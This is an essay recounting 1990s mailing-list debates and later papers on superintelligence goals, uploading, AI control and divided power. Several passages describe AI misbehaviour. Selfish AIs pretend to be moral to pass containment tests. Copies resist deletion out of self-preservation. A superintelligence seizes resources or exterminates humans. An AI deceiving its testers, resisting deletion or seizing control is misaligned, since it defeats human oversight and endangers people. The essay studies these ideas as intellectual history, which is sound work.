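Den Otter argued on survival grounds that giving an AI control might help people through the early part of a Singularity and still be a fatal mistake in the long run, because the AI would have aeons to change. But an uploaded den Otter would have just as long to change, and he conceded that neither humans nor evolving AIs can be trusted.

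### Uploading together

Den Otter worked out his plan over several posts. He used "uploading" to mean the whole range of implants and neural interfaces that could make a brain "more efficient and less organic", rather than one operation. He later wrote that the gradual method was "just fancy neurosurgery" and that clever humans could manage it with powerful but "dumb" computers. Surgeons could perfect it in simulations and on animals before trying it on people.

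For the first human tests, Den Otter wanted volunteers chosen because they didn't grasp the full potential of being uploaded. Yudkowsky asked whether he planned to grab derelicts off the street. Den Otter suggested keen gamers, saying they would queue up for the "ultimate game". He thought the risk would be small if the surgeons left the brain intact and could switch the volunteer's consciousness back to it.

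Yudkowsky also asked how anyone would test the next stage, in which an upload becomes a Power. Den Otter proposed that each upload run copies of itself very slowly, try different settings on them, and then delete them or merge with them. If a change worked, the upload would adopt it and start again. But each copy would believe, as den Otter did, that its own survival came first, so it would have good reason to resist deletion. He suggested that someone might remove the copies' free will.

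Den Otter proposed a group he called a "Singularity Club", which could have 600 members or 6,000. He wanted to make the group rich. When the technology was ready, all the members would upload and upgrade at the same time, watching to make sure nobody started early. After that, he wrote, "all bets are off". The uploads might go into separate, self-sufficient capsules launched into space by rocket, or into one shared system where they could fight or merge.

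Den Otter argued that the plan might also help those who stayed behind. If uploads kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the others probably wouldn't risk a lethal conflict over it. If uploads changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than under an AI. Den Otter hoped ordinary humans would be safe but did not commit to sparing them. When Yudkowsky wrote of den Otter's group uploading and then erasing the rest of humanity, den Otter replied that the erasing was "optional", and that every ascending mind would do it if it were the most logical course.

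Yudkowsky saw no chance of keeping millions of uploads in step as they upgraded. Den Otter thought non-sentient AIs might manage it for a while, but agreed that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself". In March 2000 Yudkowsky argued that if attack was easier than defence, the uploads would fight until one was left, so they would need a peace treaty. No human or former human could be trusted to enforce it, he said, so they would have to build a Sysop after all. Den Otter first proposed mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that deterred the nuclear powers, though he admitted it was not very stable. His plan was meant to keep its members out of a superior Power's hands, but he then agreed that it did lead back to a Sysop, "for the time being anyway", and said the main question was how intelligent the Sysop should be.

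The group also had to live long enough to carry out the plan. When Yudkowsky warned of nanowar, den Otter proposed leaving Earth in a vehicle that could support its passengers for at least ten years, or settling Mars with a larger version of Robert Zubrin's Mars Direct plan. Research on uploading would continue at full speed on the way and after arrival. Yudkowsky called this impractical and thought the most anyone could hope for was a space colony that used nanotechnology to support itself. Den Otter later replied that nanotechnology advanced enough to destroy the world could also take people into space and keep them alive there.

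Den Otter thought people could run from nanotechnology, hide from it or even fight it, but could do none of these with a superhuman AI. His escape plan therefore dealt with only one of the two dangers, and it made sense only if nobody built a hostile AI in the meantime.

### Why a copy would not do

Den Otter rejected uploading by brain scan because he thought it would produce a copy of him while he himself died. In July 1999 he called it "utterly useless from the individual's point of view" and said he opposed it as much as he opposed conscious AI. He wanted to start as an original, though he might make copies later.

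Den Otter didn't mind changing. In the same post, which Yudkowsky quoted, he said he was already very different from the person he had been at two, five or twelve, and he expected becoming a superintelligence to change him far more. He cared about staying conscious and reasonably in control while it happened. Yudkowsky found this odd in someone so ready to give up every part of his personality. If two programs end up in exactly the same state, Yudkowsky asked, does it matter whether one began as den Otter or as Bill Gates?

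Den Otter answered that his own survival mattered because "the true 'I', the raw consciousness, demands continuity". He had no connection with Gates, so it would be of little use to him if Gates outlived him. By March 2000 he was less sure of the metaphysics. He wrote that survival was "also the journey" and that "I happen to like the illusion of continuity", even if that was an irrational prejudice. Yudkowsky told him to let go of it, as Yudkowsky had done with several of his own prejudices about the Singularity.

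Den Otter's position is hard to refute as a preference. Someone who wants to experience the future gets nothing from a successor whose experiences are not theirs, however similar it is. But his tests couldn't show whether he would still be the one having the experiences after gradual uploading. A monkey whose consciousness had continued would behave the same way as a perfect copy, and a human copy would sincerely report that it had survived.

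### Whether survival can be the highest goal

In July 1999 Yudkowsky asked why selfishness, which he described as an emotion built into the brain's limbic system, was any less arbitrary than honour. Den Otter replied that selfishness might be arbitrary but was practical because it keeps people alive. He said honour often leads to suffering and death, so he ranked it lower, "assuming that pleasure is better than death and suffering". This reply is circular because it judges honour by how well it serves survival and pleasure. Someone who valued honour for its own sake could just as well judge survival by how well it serves honour.

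His basic premise also needs qualifying, because people have to be alive to act, but not for all their goals to succeed. Let v be the value someone places on a goal, a the chance that the goal comes about if they live, and d the chance if they die. Staying alive is then worth (a − d) × v as a means to that goal, which can never be more than v. If survival is a precondition of the goal, as it is for feeling pleasure, d is zero. But many goals can succeed after a person's death, since a parent's children may still thrive and a seed AI, once running, doesn't need its programmer. If a parent can save a child only by dying, d is greater than a, and the goal counts against survival.

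In February 1999 den Otter had written that any goal is useless "[to you]" once you are dead. The two added words make the premise true, but it supports his conclusion only if benefits to oneself are all that count, and Yudkowsky and Lorrey denied that.

Someone who cares only about themselves can reasonably rank survival above any single goal, because it serves all their goals at once, but it can't be worth more than everything it makes possible. Den Otter accepted this. In August 1999 he called survival "strictly speaking" an auxiliary goal, and pleasure the most sensible end. In March 2000 he called survival a "super-subgoal" and wrote that survival for its own sake "is rather pointless". He even thought suicide logical if the alternative was almost certainly endless, hideous suffering.

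Den Otter's September 1999 summary of his philosophy fits this weaker claim better than "prime directive" does. He gave the goal as "infinite existence under the best possible conditions", the means as reason, science and technology, and the motive as enlightened self-interest, and he linked to a longer statement. The same three lines open the Transtopian Principles, which Hernandez copied to a physics forum in *What is Transtopianism?*. A message-board thread, *TRANSTOPIA*, reproduces the opening of version 4.1. Neither copy names an author, but the Principles were very likely den Otter's, at least in part, because their opening matches his summary and he used the word "transtopian" in March 2000. They centre on absolute personal freedom, including freedom from the laws of nature, an idea they credit to Tom Bell, writing as T. O. Morrow.

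Den Otter also came to think that all ultimate goals are arbitrary, so he could no longer say, as he had in February 1999, that everyone who put something above their own survival was irrational. Instead, he asked Yudkowsky whether the Singularity was just another "irrational prejudice" that had become attached to his pleasure centres. Yudkowsky said no, and that when he questioned all his motives, selfishness made even less sense than altruism. But he did not ask den Otter to give up selfishness, because he thought that a selfish person and an altruist should both choose to build the AI.

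## Bostrom's case for building in concern for human survival

Like Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom thought people should eventually build a superintelligence, but he wanted them to survive it. When Yudkowsky asked about his fundamental values in March 1999, Bostrom answered that he wanted as many people as possible to have the chance to live as long as they liked and to turn themselves into new kinds of beings. If he had to choose, he would favour himself and those he loved over strangers. Other things being equal, he would also favour people now alive over people who might exist later. He therefore gave human survival a higher priority than Yudkowsky did, and he wanted it for far more people than den Otter did.

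### When waiting is right

Yudkowsky's moral argument began from the premise that nobody knows what is objectively right. In his message of 4 December 1998, Bostrom rejected that premise with his example of torturing innocent people for fun, then attacked the conclusion. If people already know some simple moral truths, he argued, one of them might be that everyone now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity. Anyone deciding when and how hard to push for it would have to take that into account. If postponing the Singularity by a year would dramatically raise everyone's chance of surviving, Bostrom felt "pretty sure" that people should wait. He wanted humanity to get better at working out what to do next, through education, research, intelligence amplification and markets for betting on disputed questions. Superintelligence would come last, after people had thought a little more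 about what could go wrong.

Yudkowsky expected delay to make things worse. Bostrom accepted that, as a rule of thumb, sooner might be better, but thought it depended on circumstances such as the state of nanotechnology, and he advised taking as many precautions as time allowed. Yudkowsky answered that delay always does harm and that circumstances only change how much. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. In asking this, he assumed that the smarter mind would be on humanity's side, which Bostrom doubted.

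Bostrom made his case without relying on objective morality. When Alejandro Dubrovsky asked why he was so confident that torture for fun is wrong, Bostrom said this was partly because nearly everyone agrees and because English speakers seem to use "wrong" for such acts. He had already told Yudkowsky that "moral" and "good" are human words, so it is no surprise if their meaning is tied to human concerns. Human morality might be an arbitrary product of evolution, he argued, but the laws of physics are real even though one could call them arbitrary too.

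Yudkowsky feared that human morality was mistaken as well as arbitrary. He parodied the argument by imagining someone five centuries earlier using it to defend a flat Earth, on the grounds that "real" and "true" are human words too. The parody works against anyone who treats a shared belief as proof. But evidence can refute the belief that the Earth is flat. Yudkowsky had written that people don't perceive moral value, so he couldn't say what would refute a moral belief.

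### Define the values, then supply the desire

Yudkowsky's plan depended on superintelligences acting on whatever moral truths they found. Bostrom saw no reason to expect this. He wrote that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he didn't see why a mind above some threshold of intelligence could no longer be bad. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise what is good, but he considered whether it acts accordingly "a different question", which depends on how altruistic the mind is.

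On 7 December Bostrom (1998) turned this distinction into a proposal with two steps:

1. Define a moral system that places great value on human survival and on people's gradual change into posthumans.
2. Give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by that system.

The builders would not have to write out the system in full. Bostrom thought that if they gave a superintelligence the desire to do what is "good" and "right", it could work out what people mean by these words, including whatever they had never made explicit, and how they intended the words to apply in particular cases.

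John Clark, another list member, objected that hardwiring certain actions into an AI could drive it insane, and that nobody can outsmart a vastly more intelligent mind. Bostrom, who did not think of his proposal as restraining the machine, replied that "if nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." The trick, he said, was to choose values that would leave the superintelligence with no wish to hurt people.

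Yudkowsky had warned that a bad definition of "human" could leave people in endless torment. Bostrom thought this risk "pretty slim" and suggested that builders reduce it by leaving out rigid rules about how to treat humans and including a clause that lets humans or their descendants overrule the system's other laws by democratic decision. The people in Yudkowsky's example could then vote to end their torment.

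The clause would help only if the AI counted those people as voters, so a bad definition of "human" could still do damage. It would also need rules about copies, because an upload who could duplicate himself easily could outvote everyone else.

When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the builders got the values wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." This admission doesn't refute his proposal, since an AI with no built-in concern for people might kill everyone too. But Yudkowsky's example, endless torment, is worse than extinction, so even a small risk of it matters a great deal. If extinction counts as 0, a good future as 1 and endless torment as −100, then a plan with a 99 per cent chance of the good future and a 1 per cent chance of torment is slightly worse than certain extinction. Bostrom therefore needed the risk of torment to be very small, but he gave no estimate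 of it. Yudkowsky put the chance that "AI coercions" would work at 1 per cent, but he had no more evidence for his figure than Bostrom had for his assumption.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much anyone could influence the Singularity. Yudkowsky compared it to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom proposed to latch on to it before it picked up speed and "try to get into the driver's seat".

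### Survival as moral insurance

Yudkowsky had called it immoral to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans. Bostrom disagreed, and added that even if it were slightly immoral to give special weight to human survival, people should still do it because they want to survive. He thought it too much to ask people to deliberately bring about their own martyrdom, and wrote that he "would not vote for that policy".

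Bostrom also argued that people who did not share that wish should spare humans as a "moral insurance policy". A few humans who refused to upload might waste resources, but the universe has plenty. If human life turned out to have great moral value, and people had let a selfish superintelligence destroy it, he thought the result would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

The insurance is worth having because it would use so few resources. Suppose that sparing humanity takes a billionth of the resources a superintelligence could use for the best possible ends, and that there is only a 1 per cent chance that human life matters morally. Sparing humanity is still the better choice if human life, supposing it does matter, is worth more than a ten-millionth of everything else the superintelligence could achieve. Yudkowsky himself put the probability that human awareness is good at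 40 per cent.

Yudkowsky used similar reasoning a few months later. He said he would not let "selfish, badly programmed" AIs less intelligent than humans wipe out humanity, because there would still be a chance that people "had intrinsic moral value and should have been preserved". Bostrom was glad to hear it and asked whether Yudkowsky would say the same of AIs more intelligent than humans, since Bostrom didn't want them to wipe him out either.

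Yudkowsky, however, worried less about resources than that building in a concern for humans could corrupt the AI's reasoning about everything else. If he was right, the insurance could do far more harm than leaving a few stars unused. Its value therefore depends on whether programmers can give an AI a lasting concern for people without damaging its reasoning.

### Whether the values would last

Yudkowsky had referred Bostrom to his "Prime Directive of AI", which was never to allow "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the machine. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer on the list, had already objected in September. As Yudkowsky quoted him, Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. His question is a problem for both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because neither could be sure whether a superintelligence would find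 concern for humans reasonable or arbitrary.

Billy Brown objected to the proposal from a programmer's point of view. Brown (1998) had already said that no constraints on a self-modifying AI would last, and two days later he explained why. He wrote that nobody knew how to build an AI more intelligent than a human, only something that might evolve into one. It would have at least several hundred thousand lines of self-modifying code, and any constraint would have to evolve with the rest of it. A fixed "morality module" would eventually break, or the AI would get around it, while a module that could change would mutate unpredictably. Brown concluded that programmers could only teach the AI to deduce its own rules and hope that it would be nice.

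Brown's alternative has the same defect. If errors build up in self-modifying code, they can damage an AI's ability to deduce moral rules just as easily as its built-in concern for people. He gave good reasons to doubt that anyone could predict a seed AI's behaviour, but those reasons don't favour one kind of goal over another.

The argument resumed in February 1999, after *The FAQ is completed!* (Bostrom, 1999) presented a Transhumanist FAQ of more than 15,000 words with at least 50 contributors. The FAQ's "inviolable moral code" for posthumans was built on tolerance and respect for human well-being. Brown called it mind control, no different from programming our children or each other. Bostrom replied that programming children differs from programming each other. He argued that changing an adult's values against his will violates the rights of someone who already exists, while parents who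 shape a child, or programmers who choose an AI's values, are choosing which of several possible persons will come to exist. He assumed that they would pick only values the person would be happy to have. He compared a posthuman with no such upbringing to a clever, egomaniac toddler with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom also denied that a superintelligence would try to escape its values. He argued that a being doesn't want to change its fundamental values, because it judges every possible change by the values it already has. To show what he meant by "fundamental", he described RatioBot, a robot in a small simulated world. RatioBot has a list that gives every possible state of its world a number. It simulates every sequence of ten moves it could make and follows the one that leads to the state with the highest number. An improved model also looks further ahead and works out subgoals for the ten-move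 planner. The numbers on the list are RatioBot's fundamental values, and nothing in its planning gives it a reason to alter them.

Yudkowsky objected that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. He said his own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom answered that people are often not driven by the values they profess, and that real changes in values, such as those at puberty, mostly don't come from rational choice. He also found "do what is right" nearly empty as a goal, much like "do what is the best thing to do".

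RatioBot shows why a mind would not deliberately discard its goals, but Brown was at least as worried that a mind could lose them by accident. A program that keeps rewriting itself could go through many changes like puberty without choosing any of them.

### Meaning what the builders meant

Brown also doubted that an AI would draw the conclusions its builders expected, even if it kept the values they gave it. He imagined one that starts from "harming humans is wrong", extends the rule to sentient life and then to all living things, and decides that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. Since its programming probably also allows force to prevent murder, it might be willing to blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Brown didn't think this example especially likely, but he knew of no reliable way to predict what a mind would conclude from a set of principles.

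Bostrom replied that builders could avoid such results by giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret all its values as its human creators intended. He thought this problem was easier with a superintelligence than with a half-intelligent robot, because people could state the values in ordinary language. This is the best idea on his side of the exchange, because it replaces a long list of definitions with one desire and makes the machine's intelligence useful for safety.

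But Brown had been talking about AIs of human intelligence or somewhat above it. Brown noted that people who share a philosophy still disagree bitterly about what it requires, and that a smarter AI would see implications nobody had thought of. Bostrom agreed that the problem could be greater for AIs of about human level, and proposed confining them or having a group of people watch them closely. Yudkowsky pointed out that the goals would still have to last beyond that stage. He also compared people trying to follow a seed AI's changes to its own code to a blind man trying to understand a painting pixel by pixel.

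Bostrom did not solve this problem. A superintelligence could understand the instruction "do what your creators intended", but programmers would have to give the seed AI the desire to follow it while the AI was still too simple to understand it, and that desire would have to remain each time the AI was rewritten.

Brown was prepared to accept posthumans holding a morality people disliked, because he thought human values would naturally have led there. He asked whether people had a right to expect more. Bostrom answered emphatically that they did if the result was selfish AIs that exterminated humans and took their resources. Yudkowsky insisted that an AI would revise its fundamental values whatever anyone did. Bostrom called that an open question and felt that enough care could "probably" prevent mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate people.

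### Hanson's test

In December 1998, Robin Hanson suggested a way to get moral AIs without first solving the programming problem. People would create many different AIs in contained environments, watch how they treat each other, and repeatedly select those that behave morally, releasing them only when their good behaviour seemed stable. Hanson acknowledged that evolutionary pressure would act on the AIs again after their release, so the only real reason to expect continued good behaviour would be that a world full of well-behaved creatures rewards it.

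Brown answered within about an hour. "If we can do this, the project has failed", Brown wrote, because even an AI slightly more intelligent than humans would work out that it was being tested and fool its testers. If 100 AIs entered the test, 10 might be moral, 60 openly selfish, and 30 selfish but able to pretend. The testers would reject the 60, raising the share of moral AIs from 10 to 25 per cent. If all 90 selfish AIs could pretend, the testers would reject none of them and learn nothing. Testers could start earlier, with AIs too limited to see through the test, but this would work only if the AIs' values stayed the same as they grew more intelligent, which Brown had denied.

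Brown and Hanson then argued about how an AI would make decisions. Hanson knew of many programs with conflicting goals, in which a separate module settled the conflicts. Brown thought it made more sense for one system to choose all of an AI's goals and methods. Such an AI would have a "unified will" and would never knowingly break its own ethics. A unified will makes Bostrom's second step more attractive, because an AI that wanted to protect people would do so without the lapses humans have. It also makes a mistake in the first step more dangerous, because the AI would follow bad values just as consistently.

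### The paper on control

In December 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky that he found the question of how to control a superintelligence interesting and hoped to write a paper on it over Christmas. He seems not to have finished one that winter. When he presented the FAQ in February, he said his doctorate and other things had kept him very busy.

Bostrom returned to the subject in print with *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He warned against builders who would make it serve only themselves, a danger that den Otter's Singularity Club illustrates. He also described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then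 growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It does this because its programmers made a mistake about its goal, not because it has any ill will towards people.

Much of the paper develops points from the list. Bostrom had told Brown that a being doesn't want to change its fundamental values, and in the paper he wrote that someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you "is not your friend". He limited the claim to deliberate changes and to minds with a clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have. He took this limit as a reason to give superintelligences such a goal. He also built on his idea that an AI should read its values as its creators intended, suggesting that people ask the superintelligence to help work out what they really want by estimating how they would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time.

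The paper does not include the democratic override, which would let people vote to correct a machine that had misunderstood them. Instead, it leaves the machine to estimate what people would want. Bostrom was aware of the danger and warned of a "false utopia" that looks desirable now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

On friendliness, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to leave the problem to the machine but had by then taken it up himself. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need. In 2003 Bostrom had no method for putting the goal into a machine. He wrote that how to understand friendliness and how to implement it needed further thought, although he also wanted people to build superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care. The two later wrote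 a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed how to make sure that AI operates safely as it approaches human intelligence.

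## The case for divided power

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about what goals the first superintelligence should have. Other extropians thought people would be safer if no mind ever got far enough ahead of the others to decide everyone's future. Some recommended a world of many roughly equal minds, some predicted it, and several did both without distinguishing the recommendation from the prediction. Even if such a world would be safer, it could be unattainable if the first mind to improve itself leaves all the others behind.

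### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity

Robin Hanson's 1998 online discussion was mostly about the prediction. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that Hanson invited 34 people, himself included, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen commented, among them More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the novelist David Brin and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist. I. J. Good, Moravec and Drexler were invited but didn't comment. Vinge answered every comment, and for two weeks in September anyone could join in on the Extropians list.

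More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence, because humans already have human-level intelligence and haven't used it to make themselves much smarter. He also doubted that a superintelligence would change everything within weeks. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which work slowly. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes the related point that more recent forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AIs might become, but much less about how hard particular technologies are to develop.

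Hanson disputed the idea that each improvement makes the next one come faster. In *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky had imagined computers as clever as humans doing the research that makes computers faster. They double their own speed in two years. Because they then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Hanson objected that researchers make the easy improvements first. If each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the last, the harder work cancels out the faster thinking, and every doubling still takes two years. He noted that computers had been making engineers more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series only as an illustration, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought.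 Neither man could measure how hard it is to improve a mind, so they couldn't settle the point.

Sandberg asked what it would take for one group to dominate everyone else through technology. The group would need a technology that others could not counter with any technology of their own, even by hiding from it. It would also have to be far enough ahead to detect rivals and shut them down, and willing to do so despite desperate counterattacks. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing on its own was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. His conditions usefully separate being ahead from being in control, but the nuclear precedent is weak because nuclear weapons don't help anyone design better ones.

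Vinge expected rapid progress because natural selection tries out solutions in the real world, humans try them out in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would by analogy be faster again. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in economic growth. Hal Finney suggested that computers might make a difference only once their total power exceeded that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. It would still be an upheaval, since the economy would become a thousand times larger in twenty years.

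Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one, which he wrote "would be ever so much safer". He conceded to Hanson that superhuman minds might be less incomprehensible than he had claimed, since perhaps their conscious part would be no deeper than a person's but supported by extraordinary intuition. He also described a race that might cause extinction. Two states with military superintelligence programmes both believe that whoever finishes first wins for good, and they take bigger risks as the race nears its end. This scenario is a problem for anyone who wants safety through divided power, because the two states are nearly equal.

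Hanson said that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied that people who worked on the relevant technologies, such as Moravec and Drexler, agreed with him. But Vinge had just cited a slow scenario from Moravec, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition goes on elsewhere.

### Brown's community of near-equals

In December 1998 Yudkowsky asked Billy Brown whether he really trusted humans more than AIs, and said he would trust an AI over any human, himself included. Brown answered that he didn't trust "any single being with unlimited power". He thought people were more likely to survive a Singularity in decent shape if a large community of roughly equal individuals brought it about, because they would "place constraints on one another". Such a community could work even if many of its members were selfish, which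 is an advantage over Bostrom's plan, which needed programmers to give one machine the right values.

Brown thought there would be time to build such a community. He found grey goo implausible, because even a specialised molecular assembler would have more components than a space shuttle. Until someone overcame that design problem, progress would come in "baby steps" and no group would get far ahead.

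The next day Brown explained how to spread the benefits of AI. Programmers would start by selling a limited code-writing program to pay for further research. They would choose each improvement, have the program write it, and install it themselves, so the program would never control its own development. For perhaps a decade, anyone with a copy would have a weak form of AI's advantages. Brown hoped that neural interfaces would then let people join parts of the program to their minds, so that "our fate doesn't end up in the hands of one individual".

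But selling the program widely also gives many more people the means to turn it into a seed AI. Yudkowsky had already warned that somebody would eventually do this, especially if the source code of a "crippleware version" was in circulation. A community can restrain its members only if it notices in time what they are doing, and it can easily miss a program improving itself on a private computer.

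Brown soon came to think that people had little choice about whether one AI would leap ahead. In January 1999 Brown wrote that this depends on facts about nature, such as how hard it is to increase intelligence. If it is hard, "we have nothing to fear". If it is easy, the first AI past some threshold becomes a superintelligence, and the most useful thing people can do is make sure their seed AIs are sane. By March Brown was optimistic about both cases. If increasing intelligence is hard, Brown expected many kinds of transhuman minds to improve together as a society. If it is easy, Brown expected a lone Power to move on to technology so exotic that it wouldn't care about its supply of atoms.

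Brown was too optimistic, because near-equals have fought wars throughout history and he gave no evidence that a mind with exotic technology would have no use for atoms. But he was right that the difficulty of increasing intelligence mattered more than anyone's preference for divided power.

### What a superintelligence could gain from others

Brown wanted near-equals because they could restrain each other. Max More thought they would also be useful to each other. In July 1999 den Otter wrote that a superintelligence would try to bring everything under its control, because "Total control is even better" than partial control. More replied that he didn't consider total control desirable or beneficial, even if he had it himself.

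In More's view, den Otter was treating intelligence and ability as a fixed stock, so that one person's gain had to be another's loss. By that reasoning, More wrote, adults should keep children ignorant, since educated children will grow up to compete with them. He saw Africa's rise as a massive contribution to the world's ideas, goods and services, not a threat. He argued that a superintelligence that helped humans to upload would likewise gain "more persons with whom to have productive exchanges". He thought only an omnipotent being could do without partners, and he considered omnipotence a religious fantasy.

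Den Otter answered that a superintelligence wouldn't have to be omnipotent to do without peers, only very powerful. If it ran into an obstacle, it could build more computing modules or experiment with new ways of thinking. It would be practically immortal, so it could take its time, and it could delete any wish for company. Peers would be worse than useless to it, because they would use up resources and might attack. Cooperation, he concluded, was for "the weak and limited". Yudkowsky disagreed with den Otter about almost everything else, but he answered "No argument here" to the claim that a self-expanding mind needs no peers.

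Economic theory partly supports More. Suppose a superintelligence can write 1,000 reports or design 1,000 chips in an hour, while a person can write one report and can't design chips. If the person writes a report, the superintelligence has time to design one more chip, so it can pay the person something and both are better off. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Sandberg had used it in the 1998 discussion to argue that advanced groups gain by trading with less advanced ones.

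But the theory compares trading with leaving other people alone, and a superintelligence might be able to rob them instead. If the matter and energy that keep the person alive could run a computer that writes ten reports an hour, the superintelligence gains more by taking them. Exchange therefore protects the weak only where somebody can enforce their property rights, which requires something like Brown's community. Den Otter's argument has a similar limit, because getting rid of rivals means fighting them, and a mind that puts its survival first shouldn't start a fight it might lose. His conclusion applies much less to a mind among equals than to one far ahead of all others. Den Otter himself later proposed an "Assembly of Independent Powers" as an alternative to Yudkowsky's Sysop.

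Although More relied partly on trade, he agreed with den Otter that some superintelligences might want to wipe humans out and that people should deal with them from "a position of strength". He therefore favoured augmenting humans over building independent AIs. He wrote that he had no interest in making way for something better: "I want to *become* something better."

### Hanson's economy of uploads

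Five years earlier, in the *Extropy* article *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had worked out what a world of many superhuman minds might be like. He assumed that people would learn to copy a brain into a computer before they understood the brain well enough to program an AI. He compared this to moving software to a new machine without knowing how the software works.

The most important fact about uploads is that they can copy themselves. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who might agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to repay the loan for its computer and body and would still find life worth living. If the loan costs $5,000 a year, a lawyer willing to live on an extra $10,000 allows copies until competition pushes the wage down to $15,000. One willing to live on only an extra $2,000 allows them until the wage reaches $7,000, and by then most contract lawyers may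 be copies of that one person.

Copying would therefore bring back Darwinian evolution, at the pace of factory production. Hanson expected it to favour capable uploads who value life even when it is hard, don't much mind ending a copy that has run out of money, and spend little on pleasures that don't raise their output. Investors would speed this up by lending to such people first.

Hanson expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, so he thought almost everyone could benefit. Someone who owned shares in firms that lend to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. He advised readers to save and to hold mutual funds and property. People with only their labour to sell would lose, and he suggested taxing uploads to compensate them, though he admitted that governments often fail to make such deals. He opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.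 The first few uploads could then fill the labour market with copies of themselves more quickly, making the transition more sudden and unequal.

Hanson also asked why the uploads wouldn't seize everything. He compared them to short people, who could try to kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because blond people might be the next victims and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore advised people to let uploads live and work among them, to lend to and borrow from uploads, and not to treat them as property. In a footnote he extended this advice to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

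Hanson's own forecast weakens the argument. He expected fast uploads to form communities that all run at the same high speed, and in one example they move about 260 times faster than people. To such an upload, a remark that takes a person one minute would seem to last more than four hours. Friendship and most everyday business with people would be difficult at that pace, so fast uploads might become separated from people in the way that Hanson associated with violence.

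Even if peace lasts, the outcome would disappoint many people. Hanson expected those who refuse to be copied to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". The uploads who replace them would multiply because they earn money, whether or not their lives are good. Hanson answered that these uploads would prefer many poorer copies of themselves to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of having children. But by then selection would have filled the world with people who have that preference.

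### An open society or a single winner

More's dislike of total control fitted his long-standing distrust of central planning. Hughes reports that in 1991 *Extropy* concentrated on spontaneous order, with an essay by Tom Bell on private law and one by More called "Order Without Orderers". Others in the 1998 discussion also wanted power dispersed. Brin credited science, democracy and free markets to people's ability to hold each other accountable, and Alexander Chislenko hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind" rather than a fragile "super-Borg". However, More's argument that planners know too little works only when planners and the people they plan for are close in intelligence, since a superintelligence might understand ordinary humans well enough to plan for them.

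Bostrom expected divided power to end. In September 1998 he defined a "singleton" as a power with no external competition, limited only by physics and by standards it sets for itself, and proposed that a permanent one would form before long. He did not think it had to be a tyranny. When Peter McCluskey, another list member, called the idea "noncoercive world government", Bostrom replied that a singleton could make it physically impossible for uploads to attack or rob each other and otherwise leave them alone. He later argued, in *What is a Singleton?*, that many independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race, or a race into space that uses up shared resources. Hanson's own model predicted such a race into space. Powers of nearly equal strength might therefore keep any one of them from ruling but still cause a shared disaster.

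Trying to create a singleton is also dangerous. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that people must stop a takeover by a single AI from even becoming plausible, because rivals who expect a takeover have a reason to strike first.

Hanson doubted that any small group could take over. In 1996 Dan Clemmensen, a list member, argued that nanotechnology would let anyone with a design, matter and energy drop out of the global economy. Hanson answered that somebody would still have to pay to invent, market and retool for each new product. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) made this criticism more general, grouping a "local singularity" with space colonies and private law, which extropians favoured, as dreams of self-sufficiency. He suspected that these dreams came from humanity's past in small independent tribes, though a worldwide division of labour had made people rich. On the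 list, he said he found it hard to take seriously the fear of a small lab seizing power, but he accepted a correspondent's suggestion that a very large company or a country might be big enough.

A commenter in LessWrong's *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky* later pointed out that an AI could speed up its surroundings by copying itself, without waiting for humans to catch up. Interdependence would then not help people, because they would not be part of it. This is a serious objection, since Hanson himself had predicted that copies of a few uploads might fill almost every job, and that some families of copies would be very loyal to each other. Copies of a single mind could therefore control an economy even if it had an elaborate division of labour.

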